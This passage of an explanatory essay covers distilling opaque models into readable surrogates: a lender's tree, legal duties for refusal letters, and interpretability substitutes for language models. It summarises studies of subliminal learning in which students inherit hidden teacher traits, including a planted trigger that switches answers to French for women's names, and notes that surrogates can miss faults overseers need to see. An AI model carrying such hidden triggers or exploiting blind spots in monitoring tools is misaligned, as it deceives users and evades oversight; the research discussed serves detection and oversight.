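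A lender could use a version of this method designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose its network wrongly gives an applicant a poor chance of repaying. The software would then fit her linear model mainly to past applicants with poor scores, which would pull her prediction towards the network's mistake even though the model's coefficients might look sensible.

The student might also leave out what caused the mistake, because the method lets the teacher use different features. If the teacher network used postcodes and the linear student didn't, an applicant's postcode could affect the decision about her without appearing in the model that she and the staff can read.

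The researchers check how stable each local model is by refitting it many times with a little random noise. In the local model for one car, five of the seven selected features remained in over 90% of the refits. But every refit keeps the teacher's weights and anchor fixed, so the check cannot reveal an error in the teacher.

By the test, the network needs as much oversight here as if it made the decisions itself. The staff can find the applicants it affects by running the single linear model alongside the local ones. Without the network, everyone would get the single model's decision, so the network changes the outcome wherever the local models decide differently. If $\mu$ is 1 or less, the network affects no applicants, though a retrained network might pass the check later.

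### The original labels the student's training data

In the next arrangement, the tree decides every application alone, but each year the lender uses the network to label the data for a new tree. The network still needs oversight because a change to it this year could change next year's tree. Biehler and colleagues note that nobody needs the teacher once the student has finished training, which saves computing power, but here that is true only until the lender trains the next tree.

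Suppose the network underestimates self-employed applicants' chances of repaying by ten percentage points. Blending recorded outcomes into the training targets corrects only part of that error. Refused applicants have no recorded outcome, so if the lender adds them to the training data with the network's score as their only target, the targets for self-employed applicants among them will be the full ten points too low, and the lender won't be able to detect the error from repayment records.

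More data labelled in the same way won't solve the problem. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) studies a teacher with a fixed bias whose student has to work on a different population. It proves for one family of smooth regression methods that a student trained to match this teacher keeps a certain amount of error however large the sample is. In the alternative it proposes, the teacher learns to predict the student's errors on cases with known outcomes, the student corrects itself accordingly, and the process repeats. In the same setting, this method reaches the best error rate that any method can guarantee. The proof doesn't cover decision trees, but the lender could try the method.

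A student's faults can also differ from its teacher's. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight ways of making neural networks rely less on misleading correlations and found that students often relied on such correlations more than their teachers did. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) found that a student could be fairer than its teacher when trained on strongly softened probabilities. Each year, the lender therefore has to check the network's labels before training and the new tree before it goes into use.

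#### Subliminal learning

Some students have picked up their teacher's traits from training data that seemed unrelated to those traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in language models and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers from its output and trained a student on what was left. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name the teacher's. The effect appeared only when the student and teacher came from the same base model.

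Other teams have since reproduced the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports it in two openly available models and traces it mainly to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The instruction shifts the teacher's activity in that direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction.

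The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also generally disappeared when they tested the student with different standing instructions from those used in training.

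Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when training all the weights of a small model. They also found it between different models, though it was much weaker:

| Student and teacher | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
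| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The controls were students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The rise is in the probability that a student names the teacher's animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap. After training on the same million number lists from a Qwen model that preferred cats, another Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama model did so in only a few percent.

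More worrying traits can spread this way too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students from the same base model, trained only on numbers the teacher generated, did this for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In another experiment, a teacher that was good at counting letters passed on some of its skill through unrelated text, raising the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

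All these students were neural networks, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about decision trees, but there is good reason to expect trees to be different. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which a network has one set of outputs for recognising digits and another with no task. The student is trained only to match the teacher's second set on images of random noise, yet it recognises digits better than chance. Both sets of outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so adjusting those layers to match one set also changes the other. If the teacher and student start with the same weights, this change tends to improve the student's digit recognition.

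A decision tree shares no starting weights with a network and has no hidden layers that link one task to another. Each leaf value is an average of the training targets that reach that leaf. A tree trained on loan labels is therefore very unlikely to acquire a trait that had no effect on those labels. The main risk is that it will learn the network's mistakes about repayment, because the labels contain them.

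The lender should take subliminal learning more seriously if its student is a neural network, especially one that starts from the original's weights. In that case, inspecting the training data for signs of a fault would not be enough. Starting from a different base model would reduce the risk, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest that some would remain.

### The original is retired but kept for comparison

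A retired network in an archive fails the test, so it needs no monitoring. The lender should still keep a copy. If someone later discovers that the network treated a group unfairly, staff will need it to find the people affected.

A network that keeps running in the background can still affect decisions. Suppose the staff retrain the tree whenever the two models disagree on more than 15% of applications. A change to the network could then trigger or prevent a retraining. The staff particularly need to watch for either model becoming outdated. If they update the tree each year but not the network, disagreements may rise because the network is out of date. The staff can only tell which model has got worse by checking repayment records.

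The network influences decisions more directly if loan officers review every application on which the models disagree. It then helps determine which applications get a second look, and that review will change some of the decisions.

#### How much does reviewing disagreements find?

The models disagreed on 120 of the 1,000 applications in the lender's test. There are only two possible outputs, so exactly one model was wrong each time they disagreed. The network was right in 50 of these cases. Someone who knew every outcome could correct the tree in those 50, which would raise its accuracy from 74% to 79%.

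Reviewing disagreements is a better use of time than reviewing random applications. Among 120 random applications, the tree would get an average of 31 wrong, compared with 50 among the disagreements.

But real loan officers don't know who will repay. If they decide correctly in a share $r$ of the disagreements, the number of correct decisions changes by

$$120r-70,$$

because the tree alone is right in 70 of them. The review therefore helps only if officers are right more than 58% of the time. At 75% they add 20 correct decisions, and at 50% they lose 10. The lender should measure $r$ before giving officers the final say, since applications that divide the two models may be hard for people too.

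Most of the tree's errors never reach the officers, because the two models agree on them. Both models are wrong about 210 applicants, which is 81% of the tree's 260 errors. Agreement therefore offers little reassurance, since the tree is wrong about 24% of the applicants on whom the models agree, compared with 26% of all applicants.

Closer imitation makes this problem worse. If the tree inherits a fault from the network, both models make the same mistakes, and the review finds none of them. A perfect copy of the network would never disagree with it and would still make 280 errors.

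The lender could find some of the shared errors by adding a third model to the comparison, such as a tree trained only on repayment records, since its errors can't come from the network. The staff should also follow up a random sample of the applications on which the models agree. This has to include lending to some applicants whom both models refuse, because the lender can't otherwise learn which of them would have repaid.

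## What the law requires to be explained

Suppose the lender's network refuses an applicant whom the tree would have approved. The staff have to explain the refusal but can't read the network, so they use the tree to write her letter. The tree gives her a 62% chance of repaying, above the 50% cut-off, so it contains no reason to refuse her. The staff pick the question that lowered her score most and write that she has not held her account long enough.

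Engineers later run the network on altered copies of her application. It still rejects her when the copy lists a ten-year-old account, but it approves her when her three recent credit inquiries are removed. None of the tree's splits use credit inquiries.

Such letters could be common. If the network refuses 300 of the 1,000 test applicants and the tree would have approved 60 of them, a fifth of all refusal letters would have this fault, even though the tree's fidelity is 88%. (The network approves the other 60 discordant applicants, so they get no letter.)

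Whether the letter is lawful depends on where the lender operates and on what each rule attaches to:

| Rule | What it attaches to | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The decision to refuse credit | In force |
| US guidance on model risk | The models a bank develops or uses | Current, but not binding |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | A decision based solely on automated processing | In force |
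| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | The deployed system, its documents and its use | Postponed to December 2027 for credit scoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system's output | Little practical effect yet |

### Refusal letters in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

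The applicant's letter fails this test. The network may well have used the age of her account as one of its 40 facts, but the letter omits the credit inquiries that led to the refusal.

An accurate letter could still be very short. According to the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A reason such as "Number of recent credit inquiries" would be enough. The lender therefore only has to identify the right factors, which is much easier than explaining the whole network.

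The commentary accepts several ways of choosing those factors. One is designed for scorecards, which give an applicant points for each factor. If $s_j$ is the applicant's score on factor $j$ and $\bar s_j$ is the average among people who only just passed, the lender reports the factors with the largest shortfalls,

$$\bar s_j - s_j .$$

For example, an applicant might get 12 points for payment history when the average is 30, and 20 points for debts when the average is 25. The shortfalls are 18 and 5, so payment history comes first. A lender may instead compare the applicant with everyone who applied, or use another method that gives substantially similar results.

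A network doesn't give separate points for each factor, so the lender needs one of those other methods. The commentary doesn't rule out a surrogate, provided that it identifies the factors that actually affected the decision. The tree can't do that when the network refuses an applicant the tree would have approved. It may also fail when both models refuse an applicant, because the two decisions can depend on different factors.

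The rules for combined systems are also relevant to lenders that use two models. If an applicant fails an automated score, the reasons must come from the score. If a person then reviews the application and refuses it, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and a person then refuses the application, the applicant should get reasons from both stages. The commentary addresses a score combined with human judgment rather than two models, but by analogy, a lender whose tree passes uncertain cases to its network could not take the reasons for those refusals from the tree alone.

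#### Do the bureau's circulars still stand?

The CFPB once went further, concluding in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), known as circular 2022-03, that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the bureau warned that surrogates and similar methods only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

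In a second circular, 2023-03, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), the CFPB addressed the sample forms on which lenders tick reasons for refusing credit. It concluded that lenders may not rely on the listed reasons if those don't accurately describe why they refused.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave the same reasons for all: it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce the burden on firms, it was cutting back enforcement, and firms had no strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. It also said that many of its documents had departed from the statutes, but did not single out these two. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", though the bureau's page for the second circular now reads only "Content has been archived".

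The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it still applies after the bureau withdrew its interpretation. The NCLC (2025), a consumer-law centre, argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation. A court may find the reasoning of circular 2022-03 persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

### The procedure actually applied

In the European Union, the case closest to the lender's letter concerned a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused to give the contract to a customer, known in court as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

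The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An Austrian court found that the agency had violated this right, but the authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. A second court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule so that CK could check her own.

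In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU set a different standard. CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the agency's system did not excuse it from giving this explanation.

The judges also considered the mismatch between the good score and the refusal. If the agency had made a separate credit profile for the phone operator, CK could demand to see it. The agency also had to explain how it reached the result that counted against her, and she would be entitled to an explanation of why that result differed from the one it had sent her.

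The lender's refused applicant is in much the same position. Her letter describes a calculation that would have approved her, not the one that refused her. The Court's words "actually applied" are hard to reconcile with a letter based on a model that took no part in the decision, though this is an inference, because the Court was not considering a distilled tree.

The lender could instead send her an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which the Court suggested a national court could accept. The engineers have already worked this out by removing her credit inquiries and rerunning the network. They have to use the network for such tests because the tree would give the wrong answer about her.

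A concise explanation of a large network has to omit something, and the Court did not say how faithful a simplified explanation must be. A lender could argue that a tree is an acceptable summary for applicants on whom both models agree, if it has checked that the tree identifies the right factors. Its case would be much weaker for applicants on whom the models disagree.

The right to an explanation also lets people contest a decision. Someone who receives the tree-based letter might send proof that she opened her account earlier than the lender thought, but the network would still refuse her. If the credit inquiries were recorded in error, she wouldn't know to dispute them.

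#### When a person signs the refusal

This GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by having a loan officer sign every refusal. The Court limited that option in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It decided that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. If a bank buys scores and almost always follows them, an officer's signature probably doesn't avoid the right. It is less clear whether the right applies when an officer truly reconsiders each application.

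A lender can't withhold information just by calling its network a trade secret either. It has to show the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the applicant's right. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. These interpretations bind other national courts that face the same issue, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

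### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles concern the deployed system. Article 13 requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system, to make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and to supply instructions covering its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the instructions and assign oversight to competent people. A lender that uses a network it built itself is both provider and deployer.

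A tree can help meet these duties, but the duties apply to the network. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as an aid to human oversight, and the tree could be one. The instructions would still have to report the network's accuracy of 72%, not the tree's 74%, and the overseers would need to be able to override the network.

None of the three articles applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for this group of high-risk systems as 2 December 2027.

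Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The refused applicant's letter would fail here too, because it misstates a main element of the decision and describes a tree that had no role in it. But it is unclear whether she could use Article 86 before December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* page lists the article in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems, so the postponement may not cover it directly. However, the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed.

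Even then, the third paragraph of *Article 86, EU AI Act* limits the article to cases where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For fully automated refusals, she would normally rely on the GDPR. A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that this may limit Article 86's practical effect. The article could matter most when a loan officer makes a real decision after looking at the network's score, because it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated.

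### Comparison models in bank supervision

The American guidance on model risk covers how a bank manages its models, not what it tells applicants. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7. The new version covers ordinary neural networks but excludes generative AI, AI agents, and rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. A seven-leaf tree consists of rules, but they come from a statistical method, so the lender probably can't treat the tree as exempt just because it is readable.

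The guidance mentions comparison models only briefly, noting that a bank checking whether a model's design is sound may find it more practical to compare the model with others or use measures of interpretability than to evaluate its theory. The lender's tree suits this purpose well. But the guidance doesn't cover what a bank should do if the comparison model performs better.

It is more informative about using one model to do another's job. Even a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and a bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis and controls. The lender built its tree to predict repayment, so the staff should have tested whether the tree identifies the reasons for the network's decisions before using it to write refusal letters.

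Supervisors would not criticize a bank merely for ignoring this advice, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards. They can still act if poor model management leads to violations of the law, such as inaccurate refusal letters. The rules may also develop further. When the guidance came out, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI. The OCC, which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

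### Does the lender have to switch?

None of these rules requires the lender to replace its network because a readable model is equally accurate. Circular 2022-03 came closest. Under its reasoning, a lender that couldn't give accurate reasons would have to stop using its network even if every alternative were much worse, but could otherwise keep it even if a tree predicted better.

Under the duties that remain in force, if the lender can't find out why its network refused someone, it can't write a lawful letter in the United States or give a proper explanation in the European Union. It could solve this by switching to the tree, but also by developing better tests of the network or choosing another model.

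The GDPR also limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose. If a tree using six facts predicts repayment as well as a network using 40, a critic could argue that the other 34 are unnecessary. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment doesn't address this. Even if the argument succeeded, the lender would have to use fewer facts, but not necessarily a readable model.

American discrimination law can pressure a lender to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, but that alternative need not be readable either. This pressure has also become less certain in lending. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that the CFPB removed the relevant test from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, and that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation.

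Rules for particular uses may be stricter. Biehler and colleagues mention that a bank may have a regulatory duty to use interpretable models. A bank with that duty can't use the network at all, whether or not a tree matches it. Rudin has proposed a limit on black boxes in high-stakes decisions, but it is not law.

The AI Act could discourage a lender from replacing its network with a tree. High-risk systems already in use when the new rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender that keeps its old network unchanged might benefit from this exemption, while one that introduces a tree after December 2027 would probably have to comply from the first day.

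The lender still has a practical legal reason to switch. If the tree makes the decisions, staff can take the reasons for a refusal from the applicant's own path through it, and all of those reasons will have been part of the calculation that led to the refusal. Staff would need a consistent way to choose the principal reasons, because a path can contain up to six questions and the tree doesn't assign points to them.

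## Interpretable substitutes for parts of language models

The lender can take its reasons from a decision tree because a tree can represent loan decisions. Suppose the lender also runs a customer chatbot built on a large language model, a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Nobody has a small tree or short formula that could do this job.

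A loan application contains a few dozen facts with fixed meanings, and the lender's models give one of two answers. A chatbot has to accept any text and choose among many thousands of tokens, hundreds of times per reply. Even if a readable student chose the same token as the original 99% of the time, and its disagreements were independent, it would reproduce a 100-token reply exactly only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

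Interpretable students are possible for narrow skills. In their SymTorch work, Tan and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert temperatures, and count the ones in strings of six digits. They searched for formulas that reproduced its answers. For the first three tasks, the candidates included the correct formula, but the search selected longer ones that also captured some of the model's errors. None of the candidates for counting was correct. A chatbot needs a vast number of such skills, and most are much harder to write as a formula than addition.

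Researchers therefore build readable substitutes for parts of a language model, mainly to study the original.

### How circuit tracing builds its "replacement model"

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers then process the information at each position separately. MLP layers are hard to interpret because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things.

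In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way around this problem. A transcoder is a student of one MLP layer. It has many more units than the layer, called features, but only a few are active at a time. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input and $h_{\text{out}}$ its output, the transcoder computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}},$$

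and training minimises

$$\|h_{\text{out}} - \hat h_{\text{out}}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

Here $z$ lists the features' activity and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The first part of the objective rewards matching the layer closely, and the second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most.

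Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this idea at the AI company Anthropic. Each feature of their cross-layer transcoder reads the model's activity at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed output of that MLP layer and all later ones. They trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The method has six steps:

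1. Train the transcoder to reproduce the outputs of all the MLP layers.
2. Run the language model with the transcoder's reconstructions in place of the MLP outputs, leaving the attention layers as they are. This is the full replacement model.
3. Choose a prompt and run the original on it. Record how much attention each position pays to the others, the factors by which the model rescales its activity, and the error in each reconstruction.
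4. Build a local replacement model for this prompt, which keeps the recorded attention and scaling fixed and adds the recorded errors back as constants.
5. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and keep the most influential ones. The result is called an attribution graph.
6. Change some of these features in the original model and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

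For example, the researchers gave a model the name of a fictional National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph's three main paths led from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying their first letters, and from there to a feature for saying "DAG".

The error terms make the local model match the original exactly. If $y^\ell$ is the true output of MLP layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ is the reconstruction, the error term is $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$, so the layer passes on

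$$\hat y^\ell + e^\ell = y^\ell .$$

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes the same adjustment, which would produce an exact match with any transcoder, however bad. If a transcoder always output zero, the error terms would contain the MLP layers' entire output, and the local model would still match the original. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the features explain the model. It also holds only for the chosen prompt, because another prompt would have different errors.

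Researchers studied this replacement model to understand Claude 3.5 Haiku, while users got their answers from the original network. Despite its name, the model is a surrogate, not a replacement in the sense used for the lender's tree, so any departure from the original is a defect.

### How closely the substitutes match

Without the error terms, the full replacement model chose the same next token as the 18-layer model on about 50% of test prompts. The researchers had kept only prompts on which the original was correct but less than 80% confident. This excluded easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Their largest transcoders had these scores:

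| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Errors in one layer change the input to the next, so they can accumulate. The transcoder also receives inputs unlike those in its training, because it was trained on the original model's activations and its own errors now alter them.

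For a given prompt, the researchers can measure what share of the influence on the output traces back through features to the words of the prompt. In one example, that share was 61%, and the rest came from error terms, which have no explanation. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share was only 37%.

In some cases the researchers could trace almost nothing. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, it refused. They could not trace the refusal to its source because nearly all the active parts of the graph at the disguised words were error terms. Disguised requests are among those a safety team most needs to understand.

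The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one word instead of another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B for the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature active on the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention layers.

The researchers also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of changing the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first feature. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer, so the graphs are more reliable for short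 steps than for long chains.

Other groups have taken up the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

#### Do transcoders find what the model uses?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a much simpler substitute for an MLP layer. The substitute keeps only the layer's most active neurons, sets the others to zero, and corrects the output with a trained linear map. Across several models, it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did but kept the language model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

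The transcoders still had an advantage for specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while individual neurons almost never did.

Many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons. Across 13 openly available transcoders, these near-copies accounted for around half of all feature activity in late layers. They were also the only features that reliably reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in another training run, and 7,600 of those were near-copies of neurons. In one with about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match.

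Transcoders with similar scores can divide the same computation into different features, which is the Rashomon effect inside a language model. If an auditor finds a worrying feature in one transcoder, it is worth checking whether it reappears in a second before drawing conclusions about the original model.

### An early controlled test with nested brackets

A substitute that matches the original on familiar text may fail on unfamiliar text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers whose task they fully understood.

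The task was to close brackets in the right order. After "([]{", for example, the next bracket to close is the curly one. The researchers used 20 types of bracket and trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences nested up to ten levels deep. They scored the models on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets.

The trained models seemed to work much like a hand-written algorithm for the task. The first attention layer computes each position's nesting depth, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

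The researchers simplified the second attention layer in three ways. In this layer, each position produces a list of numbers called a query. The model compares the query with lists from earlier positions, called keys, and attends most to the positions whose keys match it best.

- **Fewer dimensions:** keep only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training sequences.
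- **Clusters:** sort the keys and queries from those sequences into groups, and replace each one with the centre of the nearest group.
- **One-hot attention:** give all the attention to the best match instead of spreading it over several positions. This method needs no data.

They then compared the original and the simplified models on new sequences:

| Test sequences | Original | Fewer dimensions or clusters | One-hot attention |
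|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures, new bracket types | Perfect | Close match | Close match |
| New structures | Nearly perfect | Worse than the original | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% correct | Worse than the original | Slightly better than the original |

A simplified model that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On new structures, its predictions often differed from the original's, which were still nearly all correct, so an overseer who relied on it would have underestimated the original. The reduced keys and queries preserved whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but lost finer distinctions. This was enough for familiar sequences, but on new ones the simplified model tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one.

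#### Why the better score is a failure of description

One-hot attention led to the opposite mistake. On deeply nested sequences, the original model sometimes gave the most attention to the correct bracket but answered wrongly because it gave too much to others. One-hot attention keeps only the best match, so it corrects some of these errors.

Because it scores higher, the one-hot version must disagree with the original on some brackets. More importantly, it leaves out the stray attention that causes the original to fail, so an overseer who studied it would see a model that finds the right bracket and closes it, and would expect the original to do the same.

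The higher score would be a good reason to use one-hot attention in a deployed model, because the model would no longer make the errors that one-hot attention corrects. Correcting those errors also makes one-hot attention a worse description of the original model, which does make them. The same is true of the lender's more accurate tree.

#### Does this happen in larger models?

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time (one of several parallel parts of an attention layer) and tested the models on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models matched the original less well on these new languages than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one head that helped copy such words reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on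 a new language.

The gap did not appear in every test. The simplified models matched the original equally well on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. When the task was to turn short instructions into commands, there was no gap for a new verb and a small gap for longer sequences. All the models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could have larger effects.

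Evidence from larger models is less systematic. The disguised malware request is only a single case of a substitute failing on unusual input to a commercial model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) think cross-layer transcoders have not been adequately tested on unfamiliar inputs. They also point out that most reported fidelity figures come from small models and short texts.

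### Formulas in place of layers

Tan and colleagues used SymTorch to remove MLP layers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 such layers. Each layer takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, far too many for a formula search. The researchers therefore compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to eight, then searched for eight formulas to connect them.

They measured the damage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between. The original scored 10.79 on test text from Wikipedia, and lower is better. They first replaced the layers that mattered least:

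| Layers replaced | Increase in perplexity with formulas | Increase if the layers are simply skipped | Gain in speed with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 3.82 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 9.26 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 40.82 | 28.8% |

When the formulas replaced one to seven layers, they prevented only a fifth to a third of the damage caused by skipping those layers. Most of the remaining damage came from the compression. The results also depended on not replacing important layers. Replacing the second layer alone raised perplexity by almost 2,000.

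Tan and colleagues report that the versions with one to seven replaced layers offer some of the best combinations of speed and perplexity among models of similar size. Their own figures support this only up to four layers. With five layers replaced, the model has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes 5,302 tokens per second. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has the same perplexity and processes 6,048. (Perplexity is only roughly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently.)

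Unlike the replacement model used in circuit tracing, such a hybrid could be deployed, and the formulas would help produce every reply. But they wouldn't make those replies much easier to understand, because each formula uses up to 32 variables, and each variable is a blend of 1,536 numbers with no obvious meaning. At least 21 of the 28 MLP layers and all the attention layers would also remain as opaque as before.

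### Language models trained to be readable

Researchers can also train a more readable model from the start instead of imitating an opaque one. Barez and colleagues describe weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues developed. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every neuron connects to many others. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

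Each neuron then receives signals from only a few others, so the circuit for a given task is much smaller. The researchers tested such circuits by replacing neurons' activity with their average activity. A circuit could still do its task when they did this to all the neurons outside it, but the model failed when they did it to the neurons in the circuit.

The sparser a model is, the worse it performs at a given size. Larger sparse models have a better trade-off between performance and readability, but training them takes much more computation than training dense models. It is also difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even the small Qwen model above has about 1.5 billion. A weight-sparse transformer is therefore not yet a realistic replacement for a commercial chatbot.

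Gao and colleagues have also tried to link sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the activity of each layer from one model to the other. Researchers can then change something they understand in the sparse model, translate the change, and see how it affects the dense model. The results are preliminary, and a sparse model used this way is again a surrogate.

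Developers can also make the original model easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a method that retrains an existing language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens, with performance close to the original's. If a developer deployed the retrained model, overseers could study its simpler attention patterns directly, without a substitute.

### When the substitute shows nothing wrong

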